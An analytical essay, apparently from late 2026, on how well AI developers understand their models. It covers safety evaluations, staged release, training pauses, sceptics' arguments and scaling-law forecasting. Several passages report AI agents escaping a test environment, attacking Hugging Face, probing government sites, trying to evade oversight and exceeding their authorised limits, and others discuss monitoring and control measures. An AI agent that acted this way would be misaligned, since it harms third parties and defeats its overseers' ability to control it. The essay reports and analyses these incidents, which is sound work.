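When Astra was released on 3 September, only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced security work. Everyone else got a version that refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. More filters back up these refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some that have nothing to do with security.

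### How Anthropic judged Opus 5.5

Anthropic's biology thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, roughly match OpenAI's High and Critical. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 between its two thresholds, and OpenAI places Astra between High and Critical.

The companies reasoned differently, though. OpenAI relied on scores and cut-offs, while Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had argued similarly about its previous model, Opus 5, in July 2026. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new worrying traits, so it gave Opus 5 the same alignment risk rating as Fable 5, "very low". It also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and so had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

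Comparing a new model with one the company has already assessed saves a lot of work and is sensible for a modest upgrade, but it carries over any mistake in the first assessment. If Anthropic had misjudged Fable 5, it would probably have misjudged Opus 5 as well.

Whatever their flaws, system cards are more than advertisements. Anthropic, like OpenAI, published unflattering results, such as Opus 5.5 ranking last at refusing malicious requests when tested without its production safeguards.

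### Learning from use

Developers also argue that they can learn some things only by letting people use a model, because millions of users will try things that testers didn't think of. So, they say, a developer should release a model to a few people, fix the problems that appear, and then give more people access. Each step is small enough that a mistake does limited damage. If a company kept its models secret for years, the public would eventually meet a far more powerful system with no experience of the ones in between.

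OpenAI's methods offer some support for this. One of its main sets of safety tests is based on conversations from real use, chosen because existing models had handled them poorly. The company also checks each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Its system for monitoring customers' use of Astra grew out of the one it had used to monitor its own staff's work with the model. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that the only way to find out that a jailbreak exists is to try it.

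The obvious objection is that the public bears the harm while developers learn. Somebody had each of those difficult conversations, perhaps about suicide or violence, before it could inspire a test. Subjects in a drug trial agree to take part, whereas a person whose bank is hacked with the help of an AI model may never have used one. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* praises OpenAI for admitting that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight, but objects that the company was "shipping a behaviour it has not solved, to paying customers".

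Gradual release makes sense when the harm is small, easy to notice and reversible. If a filter wrongly blocks someone's work, for example, the user can complain and the company can adjust it. The case for it is much weaker when the first bad outcome might be a catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a new pathogen. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities suggest that the company accepts this to some extent.

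The argument also barely applies to the attack on Hugging Face, which agents carried out during a test. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it then had for customers would have prevented the attack. If so, its own tests had weaker safeguards than its customers' use did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered all of its training and other internal runs in which models used tools.

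### When companies were unsure

The developers' best evidence that they take their own tests seriously is that they have sometimes given up time and money because of them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers until it had a safer way to let them. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

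The new monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a good rule for people who don't fully understand what they are watching, because it makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

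In September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A test of propensity seems to have kept this product off the market.

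On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model that month, would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

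The delay slowed Anthropic's work but did not halt it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers kept the models they already had. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model in research meant to make later models more capable, to give people time to study the new one first.

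Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated shortly before his essay that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in about 92.

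### Promises that a company can withdraw

All these steps were voluntary, and outsiders can verify little about them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, in the risk section of its stock-market listing document. The commentator accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But Anthropic still decides when its safety work is good enough, and it launched Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that same autumn.

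The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors either. Its shares closed almost 16% higher that day, although some buyers were funds that had to purchase the stock because it was joining an index. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small.

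The best reason for doubt is that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

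One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones may take the lead. Amodei especially worries about authoritarian states doing so. But a company in a close race is under the most pressure to cut corners, so the new policy removed the pledge where it would have mattered most. Anthropic deserves some credit for slowing down nine months later when it was not obliged to. But it could reverse that decision as easily as it dropped the pledge, and the public would have no remedy.

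Amodei does not really dispute this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he warned the public not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside bodies they license, with power to block models that fail. "Laws are better," Representative Casar wrote in response to Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar has in mind the ban on superintelligent AI that he and Sanders are proposing.

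## The sceptics' case that the alarm is overstated

Some people do not accept that the danger calls for urgent new laws. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, resist them mainly on political grounds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue more carefully that nobody can tell how dangerous a model is without knowing where people will use it. An older complaint is that AI companies exaggerate what their products do. If so, the public has less to fear than the companies suggest.

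### Hoaxes and the race with China

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, Trump posted several times about AI on his Truth Social network. Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings* reports that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the claim that "AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". The day before, he had told CBS News that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

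Trump's prediction about the worst case may be right, but someone can believe that AI will never destroy the world and still think OpenAI doesn't know what its agents can do. Most questions in this summer's letters from Congress are about past events.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but people normally take a warning more seriously when it costs the speaker money. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which could be a reason for suspicion, but Trump can't use that argument because he says the rules would ruin the large companies too.

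Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress hurried to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He did not object to the companies choosing to slow down. Two days later he said that they can regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

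This argument about the drawbacks of rules is strongest against a moratorium and much weaker against a duty to report test results, which need not slow anyone down by much. Like Trump, Johnson does not address what developers know, but his position depends on it, because companies can regulate themselves only if they know what their models can do.

By 28 September he had softened a little. He still opposed a moratorium, but he told Fox Business that the country needs "transparency, and we need some oversight", according to KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*. Transparency would help the public find out what the companies know about their models, but it wouldn't add to that knowledge.

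### Why the setting matters

"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told Yascha Mounk in a July 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades.

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, argues that a model's safety depends on the setting in which it is used. Its main example is phishing. A criminal might ask a model for an email that tells an employee to open an attachment before a deadline. Offices routinely send emails like this. The harmful part is the attachment, which isn't part of the request, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. The developer may know that its model writes persuasive emails and still not know how much fraud will follow, because that depends on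 things like spam filters.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the safety of frontier models mostly examines the model apart from any particular use, for example by testing whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

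This argument is convincing about misuse, and it means that no developer can honestly certify a general-purpose model as safe. But it concerns a system's effects in use, not its capabilities. A developer can find out whether its model can write a working attack on a browser, as OpenAI did with Astra, without knowing who will use the model or why. The argument also weakens the companies' own reassurances, since good test results can't establish that a model is safe.

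Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects to blanket rules. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around the model or in the place where people use it.

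Agents, such as the ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment, are a harder case for the sceptics than emails. To know what setting an agent will work in, a developer must first know whether it can leave the one it was given, which depends on the agent's capability and propensity.

### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people can stay in control of AI without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". The journalist Derek Thompson disagreed, arguing that AI has risks that emerge unexpectedly and are unknown even to its developers, which justify extraordinary government measures such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

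The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that even if developers do not know the risks, restricting releases would gain a few months at most, because competitors catch up quickly and some of them publish their weights. It recommends that governments instead invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, automated tools that anyone can download have for years been better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. In biology, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic genetic material more carefully, which would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

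Resilience makes a developer's ignorance less dangerous, but defenders still need to know what to prepare for and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and in the 2024 essay they asked for red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of new things attackers can do. They wanted outsiders to lead it because a developer that builds the best possible hacking tools around its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks. For developers, they wrote, it is "much better for them to not find out in the first place".

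So two of the best-known critics of the alarm have given lawmakers a good reason to suspect that companies know too little about their products. Companies have an incentive not to look for dangerous skills, though it doesn't always stop them. OpenAI looked for dangerous hacking skills in Astra and published what it found. But OpenAI could limit who used those skills. A company that publishes its model's weights can't, so it has more reason not to look.

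Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position after the break-ins of 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that the incidents are "primarily a security story" and that known methods of AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model itself, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Some security specialists take a similar view. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, says the incident should put security leaders on alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave.

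Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they say controlling more capable agents will take new research.

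These are large concessions, because saying that ordinary precautions would have been enough if OpenAI had taken them implies that it did not. Senator Blumenthal's complaint about a lack of "basic" diligence looks much fairer when applied to these precautions than to the largest developers' testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents support their expectation that AI's dangers will appear gradually. They note that the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. That is somewhat reassuring, but agents that hide well are less likely to be discovered, so the known incidents will tend to involve agents that hide badly.

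The remaining dispute is whether control can keep up as models improve. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress in *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control is not sufficient without alignment. July's attack can't settle this, because the agents got past controls that both security specialists and Narayanan and Kapoor consider inadequate. It provides little evidence of how the same agents would have done against good controls.

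### Companies that claim too much

Congress worries that AI companies underestimate what their products can do, but companies can also overestimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor spent years on such cases. Their newsletter was originally called AI Snake Oil, and in *At a glance* they describe that project as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications".

American regulators have pursued several companies for false or unsupported claims about AI. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the agency, independent testing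 found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 in March 2024 for false statements about their use of AI.

None of these companies trains frontier models. Delphia claimed to use AI in ways that it did not, and it must have known this. But the FTC alleged that DoNotPay sold a product without checking what the product could do, and lawmakers say much the same about AI companies in general. If the FTC was right, companies sometimes overclaim because they don't know what their products can do.

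The largest companies' claims need checking too. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes a May 2026 essay on whether Google's AI agents really built an operating system for $916, and an August essay which concludes that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies behind the August essay, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

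Some executives have also been disappointed. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta staff that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. This is a reason to distrust executives' forecasts, including the frightening ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone understands the agents that already exist.

AI products disappoint partly because they are unreliable. Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products" in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and testing a model does not show whether a product built on it will be useful. Few businesses would pay for an agent that completes a job in 30% of attempts, but it could still be dangerous. An attacker who used it ten times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of at least one success, provided that the attempts are independent and the failures don't alert the victim.

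Models are also better at some tasks than others, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they underplayed this. A company could exaggerate its model's legal skills in an advertisement and be surprised by its hacking skills in the same month, and the exaggeration would not make the surprise any less serious.

### The comparison with medicines

Sceptics also argue that doctors prescribe medicines nobody fully understands, as they long did with aspirin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it steadies mood.

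But doctors can use such a drug because they know much else about it. Since 1962 American law has required the maker of a new drug to show in controlled trials that it works. The FDA, rather than the maker, decides whether the evidence is good enough, and approves the drug for stated uses at stated doses. Lithium becomes poisonous at doses not far above the helpful ones, so doctors regularly measure its level in patients' blood. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own thresholds for Astra, judged for itself whether the model had reached them, and released it for almost any purpose.

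Even drug regulators miss some risks. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it and a trial had found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators had examined the drug for particular uses, which is easier than examining an AI model that people can use for nearly anything.

Medicines do no harm while they sit in the laboratory, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Korzekwa (2023) complained in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for AI rules fail to confront the realities of safely creating powerful AI.

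Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about settings makes comparing AI with medicines even harder, because a drug trial needs a defined use and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. A regulator could approve particular uses, as the FDA already does with AI software that helps radiologists read scans, or it could require trials for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Either would give AI companies much less freedom than they have now. Drug companies need the government's permission to sell a new drug, so the comparison with medicines doesn't support leaving AI companies alone.

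## Whether developers can predict abilities before training

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the model could do real damage before anyone had finished testing it. To prepare for something like that, a developer would need to know, before training a model, roughly what it will be able to do. Developers are very good at forecasting how well a future model will predict text, but much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do as a result.

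### What scaling laws predict

Researchers call this number the loss. To calculate it, they take text that the model did not see in training and find the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p, using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the model gave every actual token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of one half.

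Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, A at about 406, B at about 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling both the model and the text takes about four times as much computing and lowers the loss to about 1.89.

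A company can make this prediction before it pays for training, which Bowman calls unusual in the history of software. This also helps explain why investors have been willing to fund ever larger training runs.

But a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.89 does not show what the new model can do, because loss is an average over all kinds of text and a rare skill hardly affects it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The loss falls by log(90)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000045, so no one could tell from the loss that the model might have gone from useless to expert at something dangerous.

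Loss is still a good guide to general ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even if one is larger or was trained on more text. But they consider scaling laws unreliable for predicting how well a model will do on specific tasks.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

In its 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI described how it tried to forecast a skill as well as GPT-4's loss. It predicted the loss accurately by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It then used models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises with automatic tests. It recorded the predictions before training finished.

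OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It showed an accurate forecast for one of the easier groups and said its forecasts for the others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This is evidence that a developer can predict an ability before training, and it counts against the claim that nobody has any idea what a new model will do. But OpenAI had chosen the skill in advance and had a test for it, and its small models could already solve some of the problems. None of these conditions holds for an ability nobody has thought of. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

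### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, gives three-digit addition as one example of the problem. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Someone who had seen only the small models might have concluded that this kind of program couldn't add.

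Later that year Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they defined an ability as emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Bowman reports varied results on the 202 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. As models grow, performance improves gradually on some tasks and abruptly on others, while on the rest it stays level, gets worse or fluctuates. He concludes that a laboratory paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but not of which ones they will be.

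In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers mark the tests. A model that gets two digits of a three-digit answer right receives no credit, so its score stays near zero while it gets steadily better at individual digits. If researchers give credit for each digit, or measure the probability the model gave to the right answer, scores usually rise smoothly. More than 92% of the sudden abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing marking rules. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition models by marking them harshly enough.

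The debate over sudden jumps in ability was political as well as technical, because Anderljung and colleagues had cited such jumps as a reason to regulate new models before anyone had shown the models to be dangerous. If the jumps were illusory, the case for regulation might be unfounded.

### A task with ten steps

A short calculation shows how much Schaeffer and his co-authors got right about this. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success on each step is p regardless of how the others went. Its chance of completing the task is then p¹⁰. The table also includes a 50-step task for comparison.

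| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

On each step the model improves from decent to very good. On the ten-step task it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, and on the longer task most of the change comes at the very end. A score can therefore jump without any sudden change inside the model. A small model that scores zero may also have learned something. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so a test with 100 questions would probably record no successes.

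Researchers can try to predict a jump in ability in two ways. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which measures even very small chances of success so that researchers can project them from small models to large ones. Researchers can also train small models further on the task, which makes the jump happen at a smaller scale, and then estimate the scale at which it would happen without the extra training.

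But the calculation doesn't show that anyone can make the forecast in practice. A forecaster has to know which task to look at and what its steps are. Small errors in the per-step forecast also compound. If the forecast success rate for each step is 90% and the actual rate is 93%, the forecast for the whole task is 35% and the actual rate is 48%. Real steps are also rarely independent, because a model that corrects its own mistakes can recover from a failed step, while one that misreads the instructions may get every later step wrong.

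Lourie and colleagues also cite work that found some jumps in ability to be "stubbornly emergent" whatever the measure. Other researchers think that some abilities appear only once a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls below a threshold.

More importantly, real-world outcomes often depend on whether a model completes a whole task. An agent that breaks into a bank's systems does the same harm even if its success rate on each step had been rising smoothly for years. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good argument that jumps in ability are less mysterious than they look, but a model can still become dangerous quickly, which was what worried Anderljung and colleagues.

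### Forecasting test scores since 2025

Researchers at Apple have made the most encouraging recent attempt to forecast scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion adjustable numbers and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted a simple formula to each benchmark:

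−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. C is the amount of computing used in training, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. The ten-step task suggests why taking the logarithm might help. If Q = pⁿ, then −log Q = n × (−log p), so the steep curve for the whole task becomes n times the gentle curve for one step.

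The researchers fitted the formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing. On average the predictions were off by 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs that had scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't predict an ability until some small models perform clearly better than chance. A 6.7-fold extrapolation is also modest, given that Bowman estimates GPT-3 took about 20,000 times as much computing as the original GPT, two generations earlier.

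Lourie and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether scores on each followed a straight line after a suitable transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy.

They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and the trends looked different on three of them. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other, which used a different number of answer choices, among other things. If a detail like that can change the trend, a developer who changes its training methods between models should be careful about relying on the trend from earlier models.

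The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Krajewski and colleagues trained all their own models in a consistent way and chose well-known benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues used models other people had trained and did not select among the tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly summarizes the research as showing that forecasts of task scores are noisier than forecasts of loss but often work under controlled conditions. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may fix some of the problems.

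*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a small neural network that learns how scores tend to develop from the records of published models. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. But it needs scores from the earlier part of a training run to predict the later part, so developers can use it for a warning halfway through training but not to decide whether to start.

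Any forecasting method will have some error, because test scores fluctuate. A model's score can change even between the last few saved versions of the same training run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) examined forecasts for OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 30 tasks, and found that the tasks whose scores changed most between these versions also tended to have the largest forecasting errors (a correlation of 0.65).

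There is also some evidence that understanding a model's mechanism can help predict its abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After reading "Mrs Dalloway" once, a model with this ability will predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Researchers already knew that a particular component, which looks back at the previous word, has to form first. In 30 small models that were identical except for their random starting points, when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. The component typically formed 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run.

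The researchers then tried to make their own method fail. They trained models on an artificial language in which looking at the previous word was useful for its own sake, and they blocked induction from developing. The warning sign still appeared in all ten runs. When they also required other parts of the mechanism to be present, the false alarms disappeared. This suggests that the lack of understanding lawmakers complain about also makes abilities harder to predict. So far, the method covers only small models and abilities whose mechanism someone has already traced, which excludes abilities such as breaking into a bank.

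### Steady averages and missed forecasts

Averages over many abilities are much easier to forecast than single ones, just as an insurer can predict how many houses in a city will burn down but not which ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, and extending a straight line would have predicted this rise quite well. A forecast made earlier would have been less accurate, because before 2024 the score was rising only about half as fast.

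Forecasters who tried to predict particular skills have done worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores AI models would get on two tests in each of the next four years. The forecasters had access to experts and plenty of evidence, and could win money. They expected a score of about 13% on a test of competition maths problems by mid-2022, but the best model scored 50%. Bowman reports that the results after one year were well above the forecast for 2024.

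Those forecasters were too cautious, but forecasts can also overestimate AI, as Mark Zuckerberg's did for Meta's agents. A company planning its safeguards needs to know about both errors, though underestimating AI is the more dangerous one.

### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software is the clearest recent example of an ability that came from general progress. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers because it was so good at this. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say the same improvements made the model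 better at repairing software.

A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found several flaws in the Firefox web browser, but it turned them into a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

A finer measure shows a less dramatic change. Anthropic regularly has its models attack about 1,000 open-source projects through some 7,000 entry points and grades the worst crash at each on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little more than twice as many, plus a handful at the next two, and took complete control ten times.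 This pattern is roughly what one would expect if an attack is a chain of steps and the model had become somewhat better at each, though the figures can't prove that this is the cause.

The improvement also followed an existing trend. The AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests, found that the model was a step up from earlier models in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. Anthropic also reported a "striking leap" on many tests outside security, which fits its account of general gains. Someone following the trend could have expected models to become much better at hacking in 2026, but it would have been much harder to predict that the number of Firefox attacks would go from two to 181.

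Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check Anthropic's account. Even if a model isn't "explicitly" trained to hack, it practises much of what an attacker does when it practises finding and fixing bugs. Explaining afterwards where a skill came from also doesn't show that the developer failed to expect it. But if the account is right, leaving hacking out of the training plan won't prevent a model from becoming good at it, unless the developer also accepts a model that is worse at programming.

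### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using loss as a warning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published on 22 November 2026, he disclosed loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep these figures secret. He calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

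GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Models below 0.8 showed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems that he and his colleagues had thought about for years. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric average) probability a model gave to the next token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that solved those problems.

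Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects that models' alignment will be harder to check at that point, because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not go past it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written-out reasoning.

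OpenAI's chief scientist admits that he can't say what the new abilities will be. He also writes that nobody could tell beforehand at what loss skill in mathematics or cybersecurity would appear. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fierce critic of the industry, making a similar point, that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

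Loss also fails to reflect some large gains in ability. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models became far more capable by learning to reason at length before answering, and Pachocki himself says that this kind of reasoning does not lower the loss. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop when the loss fell significantly below GPT-4's, they could have kept the agreement and still built all the early reasoning models. This is probably the most serious objection to the proposal, and it explains why Pachocki wants to base the limit on other measurements too.

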